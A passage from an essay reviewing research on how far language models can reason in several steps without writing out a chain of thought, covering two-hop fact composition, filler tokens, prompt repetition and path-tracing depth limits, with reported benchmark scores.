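*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that Gemini got only 18 per cent of the three-hop questions right when it answered straight after the question, but 34 per cent when 300 counting tokens ("1 2 3 ...") stood between the question and the answer. Researchers call such tokens filler because they contain nothing about the question.

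Gemini's scores are far higher than guessing could produce. Opus 4's 7 per cent on three-hop questions is less convincing, since informed guessing might score about half that. The scores also depend on knowing the facts as well as chaining them. A model with a 90 per cent chance of knowing each fact can answer at most 73 per cent of three-hop questions correctly by chaining.

### Why earlier studies found so little

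Two years earlier, the evidence for such chains was weak. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, studied Meta's LLaMA-2 models with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The singer, Stevie Wonder, links the two facts. To test the first hop, they replaced "Superstition" with another song, such as "Thriller", and checked whether the vector in the residual stream pointed less strongly towards Stevie Wonder's name. It did in about 70 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

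To test the second hop, the researchers strengthened the model's internal signal for Stevie Wonder and checked whether its prediction moved closer to the one it makes when a prompt names him. It did in 60 per cent of cases. Both hops worked in about 40 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. Results varied a lot, though, and the evidence was strong for some types of question.

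Correct answers can be misleading too. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt about the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Many texts mention her together with the answer, the United States, so a model could get this right without working out the year.

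Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out such associations by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned several models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn to join two facts. The researchers then asked the models the combined question for each of the other 243 pairs.

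The models had learned the separate facts and could usually combine them if they first wrote down the spouse's name. When they had to name the city immediately, they did no better than chance. The first version of the paper called this "the two-hop curse".

One possible cause is that the model stores Hay's birthplace in a lower layer than Russ's marriage, so it retrieves the spouse's name too late to look up the city. Balesni and colleagues therefore trained Llama's lower layers on the marriages and its upper layers on the birthplaces, but the model still failed. Training a middle layer to represent the spouse's name didn't help either.

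But the models could combine facts that appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, and they could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after Llama 3 8B had learned that the favourite programming language of a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was Scala, the researchers asked who created her favourite language or when it was released, without naming it. Over 17 sets of such facts, the model answered about 20 per cent of the questions correctly. It knew more than 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones, so if it had always combined the facts it knew, it would have scored roughly 64 per cent, about three times its actual score.

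Balesni and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches a model to produce "Hay" as an answer, while the second hop must start another look-up from Hay. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) supports this explanation. After fine-tuning on facts written in the form that the second hop reads, the model combined them more often than it combined facts it had already learned. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which models that have learned both facts fail if the second hop lies outside the range of their training examples.

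The zero and the 60 per cent come from different tests, so they don't show how much models improved in two years. The zero was for facts that researchers had added by fine-tuning, while Greenblatt asked about facts that models learn in their original training. Newer models are probably better at two-hop questions, since Gemini did about twice as well as Opus 4 on the same set.

The curse is also not evidence against a model executing Millière's program internally. Even Llama 3 8B could combine facts given in the prompt, and that is where the program's instructions and starting values are.

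### Mathematics at a glance

Greenblatt also tested models on mathematics, in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance* (2025). Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 45 per cent of a set of fairly easy competition problems without writing any steps. With filler tokens it solved about 51 per cent, and repeating the problem several times had about the same effect. Competition problems often appear online with their answers, so recall may account for part of the 45 per cent.

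He also estimated this ability as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to solve problems that a model gets right 50% of the time. For Opus 4.5 it was about three and a half minutes. The figure is rough because he had no measured times for people and used Opus 4.5's estimates instead.

By this standard, the 83rd Fibonacci number is far beyond what current models can calculate without written steps. A person writing out all 741 digits of the terms at one or two seconds per digit would need 12 to 25 minutes. But human time is a poor measure of how many sequential steps a problem requires. Someone may spend three minutes on a problem because it has many independent parts, which a transformer can work on in parallel, or because they don't know a trick that the model has memorized.

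Repeating a problem helps because attention heads can attend only to earlier tokens. When the model processes the word "element" at the start of the Tesla question, it has no information yet about Tesla. In a second copy, every position can draw on the whole question. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) compared single and repeated prompts in 70 combinations of model and benchmark. Repeated prompts did better in 47 of them and worse in none. On one custom task, repetition raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21 to 97 per cent. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the improvement didn't come from length alone.

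### More room but no more depth

It is harder to see why a row of dots or numbers should ever help, since it repeats nothing. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, worked out how it could. In their main task, a transformer receives a list of numbers and has to say whether any three add up to zero, if it adds each column separately and drops the carries. Take this list:

A = 01, B = 10, C = 73, D = 27.

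The answer is yes, because B, C and D give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 in the first column and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10 in the second. To find this out, the transformer can give each pair of numbers its own dot:

| Dot | Sum of the pair | Number needed for 00 | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 11 | 99 | No |
| A and C | 74 | 36 | No |
| A and D | 28 | 82 | No |
| B and C | 83 | 27 | Yes, D |
| B and D | 37 | 73 | Yes, C |
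| C and D | 90 | 10 | Yes, B |

In one layer, every dot position adds its pair. In the next, every dot position searches the list for the missing number. The answer position then checks whether any search succeeded. A list of 12 numbers has 66 pairs and needs 66 dots, but the procedure still takes three steps. Like any longer prompt, the dots allow more parallel work but add no sequential steps.

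A small four-layer transformer solved this task perfectly with dots but did poorly without them, even after five times as much training. It learned to use the dots only because its training data also included written lists of all the pair sums. Training on chains of thought in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't teach it this skill, since separate dots can't reproduce such steps.

Large commercial models of that period did not benefit from filler. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested rows of dots and found no gain, and Pfau and colleagues note that neither Claude 2 nor GPT-3.5 benefited. The GPT of March 2023 therefore probably gained little from the extra tokens in Millière's program, or from an opening phrase such as "The output of this program is".

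### What the filler positions hold

Gemini and Claude are closed models, so outsiders can't see what happens between the question and the answer. They also have to trust the interface's report that a model did no hidden reasoning. Brauer and colleagues avoided both problems by testing two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and running them on their own hardware for the closer analysis. They also tested Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model from January 2026. To stop it from reasoning in writing, they started its reply with an empty, already closed reasoning section.

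The table gives accuracy in per cent, without filler and with it:

| Question | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54 → 72 | | |
| Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 | 39 → 48 |
| Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 | |
| If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 | 31 → 46 |

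The first column shows one example of each type. The last type is the closest to a program, because it has variables, arithmetic and results that feed into later steps. In the example, the steps are 2 × 51 = 102, then 81, then 243, then 164. The real questions contain additional equations. Since the variable names and numbers are random, the model can't have stored the answers.

Even so, these very large models got only 18 to 31 per cent right without filler. If DeepSeek V3 does the four operations one by one and its errors are independent, a score of 31 per cent means that it gets each operation right about three times in four. At that rate, it would have practically no chance of doing 82 operations in a row correctly.

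Better recall can't be the only reason filler helps, because the largest gains came on the equations, which contain no facts to recall.

To find out what the models do with the filler, Brauer and colleagues checked which number the vector at each position and layer pointed to most strongly. In the sums of two atomic numbers, the first number appeared at the early filler positions and the second at later ones. The total appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got such a question wrong, usually both atomic numbers appeared but the total did not, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

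In the equations, the intermediate results appeared in the same order across the layers with or without filler. The whole chain appeared at the answer position when there was no filler, and was spread over many positions when there was. But when DeepSeek V3 could write out its steps, each result appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. Filler therefore seems to make a chain of a given length more reliable, perhaps because the model can try it at several positions, without making a longer chain possible. The comparison supports this reading only loosely, because it covers one type of problem and averages over many examples.

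The model uses information held at the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions, such as "Mozart's age at death plus 93" and the same question about another fact, and copied the internal activations at the filler positions from one question to the other. The answer to the question they were copied from rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's most likely answers. It became the model's actual answer in 13 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for the equations. These low rates suggest that the models also get much of their information directly from the question.

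### When filler works for other reasons

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, with 17 kinds of filler. They switched off reasoning through the interface and began each reply with "Answer:", so the model had to give the result next. Many models improved with filler, by up to 13 percentage points, but the best filler varied by model and task.

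Their results suggest that extra computation doesn't fully explain why fillers help. Random numbers and the digits of pi made Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, worse at multiplying four-digit numbers when the prompt had no worked examples, but better when it had ten. Without examples, some fillers still helped when the researchers prevented the filler positions from attending to the question. The model couldn't have used those positions to work on the problem, so they must have helped in some other way, for instance by changing how the model divides its attention.

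Filler can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to calculation. Qwen3.5-397B multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 91 per cent of the time, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero when the filler was a list of animals or colours, because it wrote long texts rather than short answers. Filler made of Fibonacci numbers raised its accuracy by 1.5 points.

That model's 91 per cent is impressive, because a product of two four-digit numbers combines 16 products of single digits. Yet its accuracy was close to zero on expressions with five to seven nested operations, with or without filler. A model can work out the many small products in a multiplication at the same time, but it has to do nested operations in order, because each one needs the result of the one inside it. The contrast is what one would expect if the model is limited more by how many steps it can do in sequence than by how many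 it can do at once, although the two tasks differ in other ways.

Computing F(83) by doubling requires both multiplying large numbers and carrying out a series of steps that depend on one another.

### Answering in the right language

*Beyond Chains of Thought* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2025) prevents written reasoning by having the model answer through the language of its reply. One prompt, for example, asks for a reply in German if 4 + 7 is the larger sum and in English if 2 + 5 is, then gives an unrelated task, such as explaining photosynthesis. The first word of the reply reveals the model's choice, so the model has to compare the sums before it writes anything. Hagendorff and Fabi call this a reasoning leap. Their benchmark has 4,000 items on eight kinds of reasoning, from arithmetic to questions about what another person believes. They left out reasoning models, which could have chosen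 the language in hidden text.

GPT-4.5 scored highest of the 18 models, with about 75 per cent. Grok-2 scored 67 per cent and Llama 3.1 405B scored 66. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 34 per cent, GPT-3.5 Turbo 22 and Llama 4 Scout 12.

Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so the low scores can't measure reasoning alone. The correct language in every item is the foreign one, so a model that tends to reply in the language of the prompt will fail even if it compares the sums correctly. A model that always switched languages would get every item right without comparing the sums. To check for this, Hagendorff and Fabi ran 800 items in which English was correct. The models averaged 86.5 per cent, which rules out constant switching as a general explanation, but a model that tends to stay in English would also score high on these items.

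The scores on the two versions are more informative when averaged. A model that ignores the problem and switches language with probability q scores q on the main benchmark and 1 − q on the control, so its average is 50 per cent for any q. Only the amount above 50 per cent is evidence that a model solved the problems.

Another of their tests used increasingly hard additions. The prompt contained a wrong result for a sum and an instruction to reply in English if the result was correct and in another language if it was not. GPT-4.5 chose the correct language 95 per cent of the time, and its accuracy hardly fell as the numbers grew. But the results given were about 20 per cent off, so a rough estimate was enough to reject them. Haiku's path for the approximate size of a sum could provide such an estimate.

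Most items need only two or three steps in sequence. In the example, a model can work out both sums in parallel, then compare them and pick the language. The benchmark measures how widely models can apply short implicit reasoning more than how long a chain they can sustain.

### Seven steps through a maze

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured the length of the chain directly. They gave models a kind of maze in which several paths of equal length lead away from a starting point. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the end of one path:

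D–F, S–A, C–E, S–B, A–C, B–D. Start at S and go to E. What is the first stop?

The answer is A. Both A and B are next to the start and both paths are equally long, so the model can't find the answer by looking only near the start. It has to trace the path, most easily backwards from E to C to A. A longer path needs more look-ups, and because the mazes are random, the model can't recall the answer.

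An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on this task alone learned to handle paths of three steps. GPT-4o and the open-weight model Qwen3-32B reached five after fine-tuning. OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, so Xu and colleagues gave it examples in the prompt instead. With its reasoning set to "none", it reached seven. A model that works backwards needs only six look-ups for a seven-step path, because the last connection, to the start, is already part of the question.

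The standard for having "reached" a given length was also lenient. A model passed if it did detectably better than guessing with at least one of five path counts, even if it was often wrong. But seven may underestimate GPT-5.4, since the models that the researchers could fine-tune always did at least as well with fine-tuning as with examples alone.

The limit seems to come from the difficulty of discovering the method when training rewards only a correct final answer, rather than from the number of layers. Models trained directly on six-step mazes never got beyond guessing, but some trained on five-step mazes could then solve mazes of up to eight steps. Xu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long mazes learned to trace at least 15 steps almost perfectly. With short mazes in the mixture, a model can learn to take a few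 steps and then extend the method.

When the researchers trained models to write down the path backwards, the models easily handled 20 steps after only 20 weight updates.

Ordinary training data might offer some of the same help with programs, because it contains loops of many lengths, and short ones are common. But code on the web often appears without its output, so a model trains on the final answer less often than in the maze experiments. Each step of the Fibonacci loop also requires an exact addition, whereas a step in the maze is a look-up.
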